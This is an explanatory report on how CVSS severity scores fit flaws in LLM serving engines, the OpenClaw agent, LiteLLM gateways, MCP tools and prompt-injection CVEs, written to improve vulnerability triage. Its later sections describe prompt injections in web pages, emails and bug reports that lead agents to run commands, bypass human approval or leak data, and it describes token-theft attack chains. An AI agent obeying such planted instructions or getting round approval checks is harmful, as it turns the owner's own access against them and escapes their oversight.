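vLLM's operators can require callers to present a key. Versions from 0.3.0 up to 0.22.0 checked it in a way that callers could bypass, because Starlette, the web framework underneath, trusted information from the web server that it should have verified. The NVD describes the effect of this flaw, CVE-2026-48746, as use of the API without the key.

Corgea lists the flaw at 9.1, making it one of two Critical entries among its 100. A flaw gets that score when an attacker faces no obstacles and can cause a full loss of confidentiality and integrity. The score looks high for what the attacker gains here. The attacker can run the model at the owner's expense and slow it down for others, but a model server doesn't usually hold a customer database, and using the API doesn't give control of the machine. An analyst who counted a partial loss of confidentiality,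 integrity and availability would score it 7.3.

Many operators run model servers without requiring a key. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach from the internet on 4 July 2026. Running vLLM without a key isn't a flaw in vLLM, so it gets no CVE and no score.

The bypass can also make the scores of other flaws too low. If an attack needs a valid key, the analyst normally rates the privileges required as low rather than none, which lowers the score by about a point. That reduction is wrong on a server where callers can skip the key. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so the operator has to notice the combination.

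### Many users on one server

A graphics processor is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so model servers batch requests and generate the next token, a word or part of a word, for all of them in a single step. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when their answers are complete. The server also keeps KV caches in shared memory and reuses them when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. Requests from different users therefore share an engine and memory, and software has to keep them separate.

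Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for failures in this sharing. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, builds a timed sequence of valid requests, then shifts their timing, cancels some, or splices two sequences together. It checks for crashes, long delays and answers that change. Because a language model's answers can vary harmlessly, GRIEF repeats a suspicious sequence and compares the answers at the first point where they differ. If the model gave both words nearly equal probability, GRIEF dismisses the difference.

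The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten, and two had received CVEs, with further requests pending. The paper sorts 13 of the 15 by type:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows down others | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

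One of the crashes was in SGLang's handling of LoRA adapters, small add-ons that let several customers use their own variant of one model. After a combination of individually acceptable requests, the server's list of active adapters no longer matched the ones it had loaded, and the server shut itself down. GRIEF found the sequence in about two minutes, and replaying its 53 events crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

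A slowdown in vLLM was nearly as damaging. Eight test clients normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first word of an answer. The attacker then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the clients' requests got a first word, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server never crashed or reported an error, and service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

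#### Why a crash stops at 7.5

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash a model server with one request scores 7.5 in CVSS 3.1, because full loss of availability adds only 3.60 to the 3.89 for an attack with no obstacles. CVSS has no metric for the number of people who lose the service, so a server with one user gets the same score as a server with fifty thousand.

OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-137657 (2026) describes a typical case. A caller can, without logging in, exhaust the memory of the proxy that links LMDeploy's machines, and the flaw scores 7.5. It would score 8.6 if its scope were changed, meaning that it harmed systems beyond the vulnerable one, but users losing access to the server doesn't count as such harm. CVSS 4.0 gives 8.7 to a crash that an attacker can cause remotely without a login, special conditions or a user's help. That is still below Critical, and the score doesn't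 depend on how many users are affected.

An operator can correct for this. Under version 3.1, the 7.5 becomes 9.3 for a company that sets its availability requirement to High, and 5.7 for a student who sets it to Low. That 3.6-point spread is twice the effect of the same setting on a flaw that gives the attacker full control. Operators of shared model servers have more reason than most to fill in the environmental metrics, especially for flaws that crash the server.

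Many vLLM crashes in Corgea's list score 6.5. A crash that would otherwise score 7.5 drops to 6.5 if the attacker needs an ordinary account, so the analyst probably assumed that callers have a key. The scoring is inconsistent, because CVE-2026-114050 scores 6.5 even though its title describes an "unauthenticated remote crash of the whole vLLM engine", and a duplicate advisory for the same flaw scores 7.5. For a server that doesn't require a key, 7.5 is the more accurate score for the crashes listed at 6.5.

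A score of 7.5 seems closer for the SGLang crash, because the replay usually worked on the first try. An analyst might instead treat the attack's timing as a race condition, which would mean high complexity and a score of 5.9. For the vLLM slowdown, High is the better availability value, because users received 16 first words in 47 minutes and so had in effect no service. FIRST's Low value covers reduced performance and would give 5.3. A team that recognises only crashes as denial of service could therefore underrate a slowdown like this by more than two points.

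#### Wrong answers

Seven of the GRIEF findings concern requests that affect each other's results. The paper identifies one, a flaw in vLLM's KV cache, as CVE-2026-7141. Zhao and colleagues ran school arithmetic problems on the server, each one alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw. The correct answer to one problem was 87 baby outfits. When that problem ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 outfits and answered 63 in all ten trials. The reply was fluent, and the server reported no error.

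VulDB, which published the CVE, scored it 5.6. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy of the record, gives the vector as a network attack with high complexity, no privileges required, and low harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The record is now tagged "disputed". An unnamed third party argues that vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and that different groupings cause tiny rounding differences that can change an answer. In this party's view, there is nothing to fix, and users who want identical answers can turn on a setting for that. A proposed patch didn't solve the problem, according to the record.

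The paper's evidence doesn't quite settle whether the trigger disturbs the server's stored state or only changes rounding. A normal request run beside the victim's caused no change, which counts against ordinary variation. But when the trigger's text was replaced with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. The paper interprets this as a sign that the trigger disturbs the stored state without passing on its own words. Rounding would also fit, since it depends on the shape of a batch and not on what another user wrote. Repeating the experiment with vLLM's setting for identical answers switched on would be a good test of the two explanations.

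If rounding is the cause, the flaw shouldn't have a score. If the cache is the cause, 5.6 is still odd, because the experiment showed harm only to integrity, which would score 3.7 if low and 5.9 if high. The low rating fits FIRST's definition better, since the attacker can't choose the victim or the wrong answer. The flaw would then score 3.7 whether the wrong answer was a number of baby outfits or a dose of medicine.

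#### Leaks between users

Scores for leaks between users vary more than scores for crashes, because confidentiality impact can be rated Low or High and analysts disagree about how hard the attack is. Corgea's list includes several such leaks in vLLM. It gives only their scores, so the last column shows metric values that would produce those scores.

| Flaw | What one user can learn or affect | Score | Values that fit |
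|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-105752 | Whether someone else has sent a particular opening text | 3.1 | High complexity, low privileges, low confidentiality harm |
| CVE-2026-105755 | Another request's stored data in a ranking task | 4.2 | High complexity, low privileges, low harm to integrity and availability |
| CVE-2026-73558 | Another user's data | 5.3 | Low confidentiality harm |
| CVE-2026-53923 | Leftover contents of the graphics processor's memory | 7.5 | High confidentiality harm |

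CVE-2026-105752 involves the cache salt, a value that a company attaches to its requests so that only requests with the same salt share cached results. vLLM dropped the salt in some follow-up requests that used tools, and a customer could again find out from the cache what others had sent. (In CVE-2026-105756, a malformed salt crashes the whole engine on servers that use LMCache's multiprocess mode. That flaw scores 6.5, so breaking the service with the salt counts for twice as much as defeating its purpose.)

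A high complexity rating may overstate how hard this kind of leak is to exploit. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how quickly llama.cpp answered when an opening text was already in its cache and when it wasn't. The two sets of times didn't overlap for any of four models, even over a real internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. With low complexity, the score would rise from 3.1 to 4.3. That is still modest, which seems right for an attacker who can only confirm a guess.

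The same researchers found a much worse leak in llama.cpp. The server can save a conversation and restore it later, but it didn't check who had saved it. A client with a valid login could restore another client's conversation, and did so in 200 of 200 trials. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack by a logged-in user over the network that harms only confidentiality scores 6.5 if the loss is High and 4.3 if it is Low. Reading someone's complete conversation is serious enough for High in most settings, but 6.5 is still a point lower than the score for an anonymous request that crashes the server, even though an operator can restart the server in minutes and can't undo a leak.

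## How are flaws in agent software and gateways scored?

Agent software can read its owner's files and send messages from their accounts, and a gateway holds a company's keys to its model providers. Most recorded flaws in both are ordinary software flaws, such as a login check that relies on the wrong field, and an attacker can often exploit them without deceiving a model. CVSS can describe these flaws, but analysts disagree, mostly about how much of the data and access reachable through the software they should count as harm.

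### 470 advisories for one agent

Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the component containing the flaw and the stage of an attack where it helps, and read the code changes that fixed a selection of them. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still merging the earlier fixes, and 247 more came by mid-April.

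OpenClaw has its own gateway, which authenticates connections and passes messages between the chat apps, the agent and the machine where commands run.

| Component | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other components and checks their logins | 121 | 26% |
| Messaging channels | Receive orders from Telegram, Slack and similar apps | 119 | 25% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
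| Tool dispatch | Carries out file, browser and other actions | 69 | 15% |
| Container boundary | Isolates commands from the owner's machine | 39 | 8% |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities from outside sources | 28 | 6% |
| Agent context | Assembles the text that the model reads | 11 | 2% |
| Three others | Host system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1% |

Seven of the gateway's flaws are Critical and 47 are High, together making up 45% of its advisories. The container boundary has two Critical flaws and 14 High ones, or 41% of its advisories. In the wider collection by Shifat and colleagues, the share rated High or above is 65%. OpenClaw's shares may be lower because people reported small problems that a less closely watched project would have fixed without an advisory.

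Prompt injection falls mainly under the agent context, which has only 11 advisories. That count understates the model's role, because the model normally issues the commands that the command policy checks.

Counting advisories can also make one mistake look like many. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and developers wrote the code for each one separately. Thirteen advisories record the same error: identifying a permitted sender by a name that senders can change. On Nextcloud Talk, an owner who allowed messages from "alice" meant the account with that permanent identifier, but OpenClaw also accepted anyone whose display name was "alice". On Telegram, it accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim. One of the project's tests had checked that matching by username worked, and the developers reversed its expected result when they fixed the flaw.

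Suwansathit and colleagues trace these flaws to OpenClaw's components making separate trust decisions, with nothing checking a request along its whole path. They argue that one shared function for checking identities would have prevented all 13 errors. The command policy judged commands by their wording, which the shell that ran them could interpret differently. The container code passed its settings to Docker, the program that creates the containers, without checking whether those settings turned off isolation. Fixing this added 691 lines of code and removed six.

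Their detailed analysis relies mostly on the February advisories and covers 35 of the 119 messaging flaws and 40 of the 121 gateway flaws, so the diagnosis is less certain for later flaws. But Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, also traced the problems to recurring failures at trust boundaries, after studying 180 security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page and 162 Reddit posts. Some of the posts describe gateways exposed to the internet, disabled sandboxes and passwords stored as plain text. These are often the operator's choices, so many would never get a CVE or a score.

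A CVSS score can't record that several flaws share a cause. A security team sees 13 messaging flaws with 13 scores, and has no sign that a fourteenth platform would probably have the same problem. A team that follows only CVEs will see even fewer flaws. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public trackers had listed more than 100 OpenClaw advisories by April but only a little over ten published CVEs, though other organisations counted differently and reached higher totals.

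### One link and full control

The owner of an OpenClaw installation manages it through a web page called the Control UI, which stores a token for logging in to the gateway. In versions before 2026.1.29, a link to this page could include the address of a different gateway, and the page would connect to that address and send it the token as soon as it loaded. An attacker who got the owner to click such a link or visit a malicious site could therefore use the token to log in to the real gateway, loosen its restrictions and run commands. The makers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-25253, by asking the owner to confirm a new address.

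MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the CVE Program and writes records for products that no other CNA covers, wrote the record *CVE-2026-25253 (GCVE-0-2026-25253)* (2026). It gives the flaw a CVSS version 3.1 score of 8.8. The vector describes a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges but requires some action by the victim. Scope is unchanged, and the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High.

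Network is a better choice of attack vector than local, even when OpenClaw's gateway listens only on its own machine. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) explains that the attack still works in that setup because the victim's browser makes the connection. The user interaction metric, set to required, accounts for the victim's click. CISA's SSVC assessment in the same record is consistent with this scoring. It lists the attack as not automatable, with total technical impact.

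The NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) shows no version 4.0 assessment from NIST. Opening the link would probably count as passive interaction, which would give the flaw a version 4.0 score of 8.7, almost the same as its existing score.

MITRE counted everything the attacker can do with the token, not just its theft. This is reasonable because the token, unlike the leaked password in FIRST's example, has a known use, which is to give access to the gateway that issued it.

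Analysts treated other leaks of OpenClaw's gateway credentials differently.

| Flaw | How the credentials leak | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | The owner opens a malicious link | High | High | High | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-26322 | A tool call gives the attacker's address as the gateway | High | Low | Low | 7.6 |
| CVE-2026-41342 | The setup program trusts a gateway it finds on the network | High | High | None | 7.3 |

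The GitHub Advisory Database provides the vectors for CVE-2026-26322 (*OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override*, 2026) and CVE-2026-41342 (*OpenClaw*, 2026). If the analysts had assumed full harm each time, as MITRE did, the scores would be 8.8, 8.8 and 8.0. The differences in assumed harm are hard to justify if the stolen credentials give an attacker the same powers over the same gateway. A user who patched in order of score would treat two of these leaks as clearly less urgent, mainly because their analysts stopped tracing the attack at an earlier step.

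In July 2026, GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) listed another leak, in which OpenClaw could send gateway credentials to a local address that the model had supplied. Such leaks are to be expected if each piece of code that opens a connection determines separately where the credentials may go.

### Several flaws, one attack

Suwansathit and colleagues report that an attacker who starts without a login can combine three OpenClaw flaws, each rated Moderate or High in its advisory, to achieve remote code execution. OpenClaw accepts a gateway address from an untrusted caller and sends its token there. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real gateway and changes the rules on which commands need the owner's approval. The agent's next command can then run the attacker's code on the owner's machine.

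The combination is plausible, but the advisories the study cites don't quite support the ratings. For the last step, it cites the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-28466 and which GitHub rates Critical. That advisory describes a slightly different flaw, in which a caller marks their own command as already approved, and it lists different code changes from the one in the study. The study also assigns the first step to the advisory for CVE-2026-25253, but GitLab's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) links the same code change to CVE-2026-26322.

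"Without a login" also needs qualifying. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, only authenticated operators and trusted automation can normally make the tool call in CVE-2026-26322. An outsider would have to influence the model that makes the call or start another way, such as with the malicious link.

#### How a chain gets a score

CVSS is meant for single flaws, but FIRST lets an analyst publish an additional score for a chain of flaws. The analyst should list each flaw and its score. The combined vector takes its attack conditions from the flaw that lets the attacker in and its harm from the flaw that does the damage. In FIRST's example, one flaw gives full control to someone who already has an account on the machine, which scores 7.8. Another lets a remote attacker do slight harm if a user cooperates, which scores 6.3. Together they let the remote attacker take full control, which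 scores 8.8.

The result is less striking for OpenClaw. CVE-2026-28466 has a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.9 and requires a login to the gateway, which the malicious link supplies. The chain therefore needs a click but no privileges, and with the same harm it scores 9.6.

An attack that anyone with a website can try, but that needs a user's help, scores lower than one that requires a token. When the scope is changed, the formula gives a weight of 0.68 to needing an ordinary account and 0.62 to needing a user's help. These weights are nearly equal, although many more people can send a link than can log in to someone's personal agent. Both attacks score as Critical, and an analyst would have to explain the difference in words.

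Analysts usually score advisories one at a time for practical reasons. The CVE Program normally gives separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix separately, and a chain has no identifier of its own. The flaws in a chain may also become public at different times. OpenClaw's makers fixed the malicious-link flaw in version 2026.1.29 and the other two flaws in version 2026.2.14. The advisories in GitHub's global database date from 2 February, 17 February and 2 March. Even if the analyst who scored the malicious-link flaw had known about the other two, publishing a score for the chain would have alerted attackers to flaws that had no fix.

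An advisory can describe how two flaws combine if its writers know about the combination, but this requires the same people to handle both flaws at once. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes two flaws that could do more damage together. Someone who had logged in to the gateway could create or control agent sessions, and some client programs approved risky actions without properly asking the user.

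#### What a sorted list hides

A user of an old version of OpenClaw might sort these flaws by score and get 9.9 for the approval bypass, 8.8 for the link and 7.6 for the tool call. The list doesn't show that the lower two supply the token that the highest one requires. The order also depends on where the user's data comes from, because GitLab lists the approval bypass at 9.9 under its GitHub identifier and at 8.8 under its CVE identifier. If the user's data has the 8.8 score, none of the three flaws is rated Critical, and a company that rushes to patch only Critical flaws could leave the whole chain in place for weeks.

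The two entries differ only in scope. OpenClaw's gateway can run commands on other machines, such as developers' workstations and build servers, so a changed scope makes sense for a company that has connected several. An unchanged scope is easier to justify if the gateway and the commands run on one laptop under the same user's control. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* gives the flaw 9.4 under version 4.0, with full harm to subsequent systems. Without that harm, the flaw would score 8.7.

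### How much did the caller already have?

An analyst should score a flaw only on what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before. OpenClaw's developers trust anyone logged in to the gateway and any plugins the owner has installed. They recognise a flaw when someone gets past a further barrier, such as an approval, a sandbox or a list of permitted commands.

Two flaws that cross such barriers have very different scores. The approval bypass scores 9.4 under version 4.0. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has allowlist exec-guard bypass via env -S* (2026) describes a way around the list of permitted commands and scores it 5.3. In both cases, an attacker with an ordinary login can use the network to run commands the owner hadn't permitted, and the analysts chose the same values for how hard the attack is. For the allowlist bypass, they rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity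 and availability as Low and found no harm beyond OpenClaw.

Low harm is an odd rating for running forbidden commands. It might make sense if the caller could already do most of the damage by permitted means. Where the list is the only thing keeping a limited user from the rest of the machine, the harm would be High and the score 8.7. Owners need to know which case applies to their own installation, and they can't learn that from the score.

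OpenClaw's makers trust the model less than the owner. A May advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) on changes to OpenClaw's settings keeps a High rating, even though only the owner can use the affected entry point, because the model is "not a trusted principal". A scorer who treated the owner as the attacker would find little impact, since owners are already allowed to change their own settings.

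### What a gateway's keys open

LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, exposed the gateway's stored credentials. Its CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8 is possible only with unchanged scope, so the analyst counted the loss of the database but not harm to the services that the stolen credentials give access to. The CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 is consistent with this, because full harm to subsequent systems would have raised it to 10.0.

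FIRST asks analysts to assume a reasonable worst case. That supports counting the harm an attacker could do with keys stolen from a gateway, even though an analyst can't know whether a particular key has a two-dollar limit or administrator rights. A gateway needs working keys to do its job unless it serves only the company's own models. The main argument for leaving that harm out is that the attacker doesn't break into OpenAI's or Amazon's systems, which work as designed when they accept a valid key.

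Counting the keys as a change of scope would raise a 9.8 by only 0.2, but it affects lower scores more. A flaw that only let a stranger read the stored keys would score 7.5 with unchanged scope and 8.6 with changed scope.

Counting harm to other systems also raises the score when the attacker needs an account, as with CVE-2026-35029, another LiteLLM flaw. LiteLLM didn't check that a caller who changed its configuration was an administrator, so any logged-in user could change it and use the new settings to run code on the gateway. Such an attack scores 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 if the scorer counts full harm to the gateway alone, and 9.9 and 9.4 if the scorer also counts full harm to other systems. The higher scores seem preferable because an employee whose own key is limited to $10 of use a month could obtain every provider key the company has.

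Some gateway flaws do nearly all their harm to systems other than the gateway. LiteLLM's blank-identity flaw let a caller with an invented key reach the tools behind the gateway, which might be a weather service or the company's customer database. LiteLLM itself could keep running normally, so an analyst who looked only at LiteLLM would find little harm to record.

CVSS also has no metric for financial loss. A thief can run up a large bill on a stolen key without reading private data, changing anything or interrupting the service, at least until the spending limit cuts everyone off. Patching doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied. GitHub's advisory on OpenClaw's approval bypass recommends replacing the gateway's credentials if users suspect a leak, and the same applies to the provider keys in LiteLLM. A scanner that checks only version numbers will mark the gateway as fixed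 even if the stolen keys still work.

### Developer tools that a website can attack

Developers use small programs on their own computers to build and test MCP connections. Two of these programs had flaws that let an outsider run commands on the developer's computer.

MCP Inspector is a tool for testing MCP servers. It has a web page for the developer and a proxy, a helper program that starts the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't check who was sending it requests. A malicious website open in the developer's browser could send it one and make it start a program. This flaw, CVE-2025-49596, scores 9.4 under version 4.0. Its vector describes a network attack that needs nothing but passive interaction by the victim, and it records High harm of every kind to both the vulnerable system and subsequent systems.

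The other program, mcp-remote, lets an AI application that supports only local MCP servers use one on the internet. When it connected, the server could send back a web address for logging in, and mcp-remote opened the address without checking it properly. A malicious server could use this to run commands. JFrog found the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, which scores 9.6 under version 3.1:

AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H

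Local would be the wrong attack vector for mcp-remote and MCP Inspector, even though both run on a developer's own computer. mcp-remote receives the harmful data directly from a server on the internet. MCP Inspector's proxy, like OpenClaw's gateway, accepts requests over a network connection that a browser can also use. Restricting a service to its own machine therefore protects it less if it accepts ordinary web connections. The restriction protects LMCache better, because LMCache's server expects messages in a custom format that a web page would have trouble producing.

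The User Interaction metric fits less well. For MCP Inspector, Passive is a fair description because the developer only has to visit a page while the tool is running. With mcp-remote, the developer has to choose the malicious server, which seems closer to Active under version 4.0. But they may choose it only once, by saving its address in a settings file, and the program then connects whenever the application starts. If an attacker takes over a server that was legitimate when the developer chose it, the victim does nothing new. An analyst could then defend a value of None, which would raise the score from 9.6 to 10.0.

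The decision about other systems matters more, because it determines the severity band for both of these flaws and for OpenClaw's malicious link.

| Flaw | What the victim does | Published score | No harm to other systems | Full harm to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | Opens a link or page | 8.8 (3.1) | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | Opens a page | 9.4 (4.0) | 8.7 | 9.4 |
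| mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514 | Connects to a server | 9.6 (3.1) | 8.8 | 9.6 |

In all three cases, the attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. The analysts counted harm to other systems for the two MCP tools, whose flaws are rated Critical. They did not count it for OpenClaw, even though it is the one people connect to their messaging accounts and leave running, so its flaw is rated High.

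## How is a flaw scored when the attack works through the model?

An attack on an LLM-in-the-loop flaw works only if a model produces the command, query or tool call that does the damage. CVSS has no metric for the model, so analysts have to score its role in the attack with metrics that FIRST designed for attackers, victims and machines.

Ma and colleagues define such a flaw as a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs". They found 41 flaws that meet this definition and sorted them by what the software does with the model's output. The definition excludes CVE-2024-11394, in which a malicious model file runs code when Hugging Face's Transformers library loads it, because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

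| Category | What the software does | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Runs code or a formula that the model wrote | 20 |
| Generated query | Sends a database a query that the model wrote | 7 |
| Agent or tool action | Lets the model choose a tool or what to give it | 7 |
| Output rendering | Displays the model's output as web content without making it safe | 4 |
| Output parsing | Turns the model's output into calls to other code | 3 |

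To find these flaws, the researchers collected 2,888 flaw records for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr. Five researchers then judged by hand whether each attack needed a model. Another 75 flaws affected language-model software but didn't need one, and the other 2,772 had nothing to do with language models.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are Critical. The body of the paper puts this share 28.8% above the average for other flaws in language-model software and 35.1% above the average for conventional flaws, apparently meaning percentage points. The abstract gives 15.5% and 30.3% for the same comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. About 22% of the other flaws in language-model software are Critical if the body is right, close to the 20% in Shifat and colleagues' advisories, or about 36% if the abstract is right.

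The 51.2% is uncertain. Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. The sample isn't random, because bounty hunters earn more for severe flaws and so look for them. Nearly half of the flaws also involve software that runs whatever code the model writes. A flaw that lets attackers run their own code usually gets a high score however they do it, so the model may have little to do with the severity.

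### Records filed as prompt injection

MITRE's CWE list has included prompt injection since version 4.16, as *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The label applies when a program builds a prompt from outside text in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that text from the developer's instructions.

GCVE's *CWE-1427* listed 19 records with this label in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL's *CWE-1427* listed 32 by early December. These two lists and an older copy of GCVE's list give the full vectors of 26 records.

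Two of the 26 seem to have nothing to do with AI. One concerns IBM's i operating system and the other an installer from Johnson Controls, and in both an attacker gets a program to load the wrong file. That fits CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths, so someone probably typed 1427 instead of 427. Taking each record's highest score across CVSS versions, three of the other 24 are Critical, nine are High, eleven are Medium and one is Low. Three Critical records out of 24 is far below the 51.2% in Ma and colleagues' collection, which suggests that their figure doesn't hold for prompt injection in general.

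The next table gives the vectors for three of the 24.

| Metric | GitLab, CVE-2026-96893 (3.1) | Amazon Strands, CVE-2026-78379 (3.1) | Amazon Strands, CVE-2026-78379 (4.0) | MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 (3.1) | MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | – | – | Present | – | None |
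| Privileges required | Low | None | None | None | None |
| User interaction | Required | None | None | Required | Passive |
| Confidentiality | High | High | High | High | High |
| Integrity | High | High | High | High | High |
| Availability | None | High | High | High | High |
| Harm to other systems | Scope unchanged | Scope unchanged | None | Scope unchanged | None |
| Score | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

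In GitLab, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands in another user's name. In Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's library of tools for agents, a crafted prompt could make one tool run Python code without the human approval it normally requires. MoviePilot's agent reads web pages and torrent descriptions and can run commands on its host, so instructions hidden in those texts could make it run commands.

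The MoviePilot flaw scores higher than the Strands flaw in version 3.1 but lower in version 4.0, even though the facts are the same. Amazon decided that the Strands attack depends on special conditions, which lowers that flaw's score by 1.7 points in version 3.1 but by only 0.1 in version 4.0.

An analyst could reasonably have disagreed with VulnCheck's score for the MoviePilot flaw on three metrics. The table changes one metric at a time.

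| Question | VulnCheck's answer | Other answer | Version 3.1 score with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model's unreliability make the attack complex? | No | Yes | 7.5 |
| Does someone who gives the agent a task take part in the attack? | Yes | No | 9.8 |
| Does the attack harm systems beyond MoviePilot's own? | No | Yes | 9.6 |

If the analyst answered both of the last two questions the other way, the score would be 10.0. Analysts who agree on what the attacker's commands can do on the host could therefore score the flaw anywhere from 7.5 to 10.0.

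### When the model sometimes refuses

A hidden instruction may work on a model in one run and fail in the next, whereas an ordinary command injection either works on a given version of a program or doesn't. For this reason, the CWE-1427 entry tells developers to repeat each test several times. It also tells them to test again whenever they change the model.

The case for high attack complexity is that success depends on something the attacker doesn't control. The case against is that the attacker can usually try again at almost no cost. If a message works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, sending 20 messages gives a 64% chance of at least one success. (Attempts may not be independent, since a model that ignores an instruction once may keep ignoring it.)

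FIRST counts a race condition as an obstacle even though an attacker can retry it until it works. By analogy, an attack that fools the model only occasionally should have high complexity in CVSS 3.1 or an attack requirement in CVSS 4.0, but 19 of the 24 records list neither.

The scorers may be assuming a reasonable worst case, in which the operator has chosen a model that nearly always complies. This is defensible if the choice of model counts as a reasonable setting. But the score then depends on how readily the model complies, which the record rarely mentions.

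Amazon's record for Kiro Web, a hosted tool for writing software, is an exception. In CVE-2026-136267, an attacker's content could cause commands to run in a customer's development environment if the agent repeated that content to the user. The record lists five models with which this could happen, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon marked the flaw as having an attack requirement and scored it 7.5 under version 4.0. If Amazon had treated the choice of model as an ordinary setting, the score would be 8.6.

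GitLab's two records show that even one company can rate attack complexity inconsistently. The older flaw, CVE-2024-3303, let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). GitLab rated its complexity High, for a score of 6.4. The 2026 flaw has the same values for every other metric, but GitLab rated its complexity Low, for a score of 7.3. The descriptions suggest the opposite ratings, because only the 2026 description says the attack works "under certain conditions".

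The choice of attack complexity matters even more for flaws that harm other systems. CVE-2026-54142 affects OpenHuman, a desktop agent that connects to its owner's Gmail, Slack and Notion accounts. A message from a stranger could get a background agent to send mail or disclose data. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* gives the flaw a score of 8.7 with high complexity, and lists the model's unpredictable compliance as one of two practical limits on the attack. The score fits full loss of confidentiality and integrity with a changed scope, and would rise to 10.0 with low complexity.

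### Is asking for a summary user interaction?

Someone who asks an agent to summarise a malicious web page takes part in the attack, even though they have no reason to suspect the page, so User Interaction is Required under version 3.1. The Passive value in version 4.0 fits better, because the user is only doing something ordinary. VulnCheck chose Passive for MoviePilot and for two similar agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha.

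Fifteen of the 24 records require some interaction and nine don't. Some of the nine are easy to justify. The project behind nnU-Net, a tool for analysing medical images, had an agent that sorted bug reports and started automatically whenever someone submitted one. An attacker could submit a report containing instructions, and nobody else had to do anything. OpenHuman's background agents are similar because they run every 20 minutes by default.

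Standing instructions are harder to score. Suppose a user tells an agent once to summarise new mail every morning, and an attacker's email arrives a month later. A User Interaction value of None seems better here, because nobody has to act after the attacker does. The agent runs only because the user set it up, but the same is true of a mail server. An agent that summarises mail only when its user asks would still get Passive. For a flaw that gives full control of the agent's machine, the version 4.0 score is 9.3 with None and 8.7 with Passive.

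Amazon has scored flaws exploited through the model in two different ways for one library, Strands Agents Tools. Three flaws let a crafted prompt switch off a safeguard, and Amazon rated all three as having an attack requirement.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Safeguard the prompt could switch off | User interaction | Score (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18733 | 0.8.0 | Human approval for system commands | Active | 7.5 |
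| CVE-2026-78379 | 0.8.5 | Human approval for Python code | None | 9.2 |
| CVE-2026-115415 | 0.8.6 | Masking of passwords and keys | Active | 5.9 |

The first two flaws have nearly the same effect, since someone who can run Python code on a machine can usually run system commands too. Their scores differ by 1.7 points only because they were given different values for user interaction. Both attacks bypass the person who would have approved the code, which may be why Amazon chose None for the second, but it doesn't explain why the first was scored differently. In both cases the prompt also has to reach the agent somehow. Active is a poor fit if the agent reads the prompt in a document during ordinary work, and None is a poor fit if a user has to paste it in.

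### Whose privileges count?

Privileges Required covers the access an attacker needs before the attack, which is easy to confuse with the access the attack uses when it works through prompt injection. In MoviePilot, the attacker needs no account, but the agent runs the injected commands in an administrator's session. VulnCheck correctly set Privileges Required to None and counted the administrator's powers as harm. An analyst who recorded the victim's login as a requirement would lower the score because of the same access that makes the attack dangerous.

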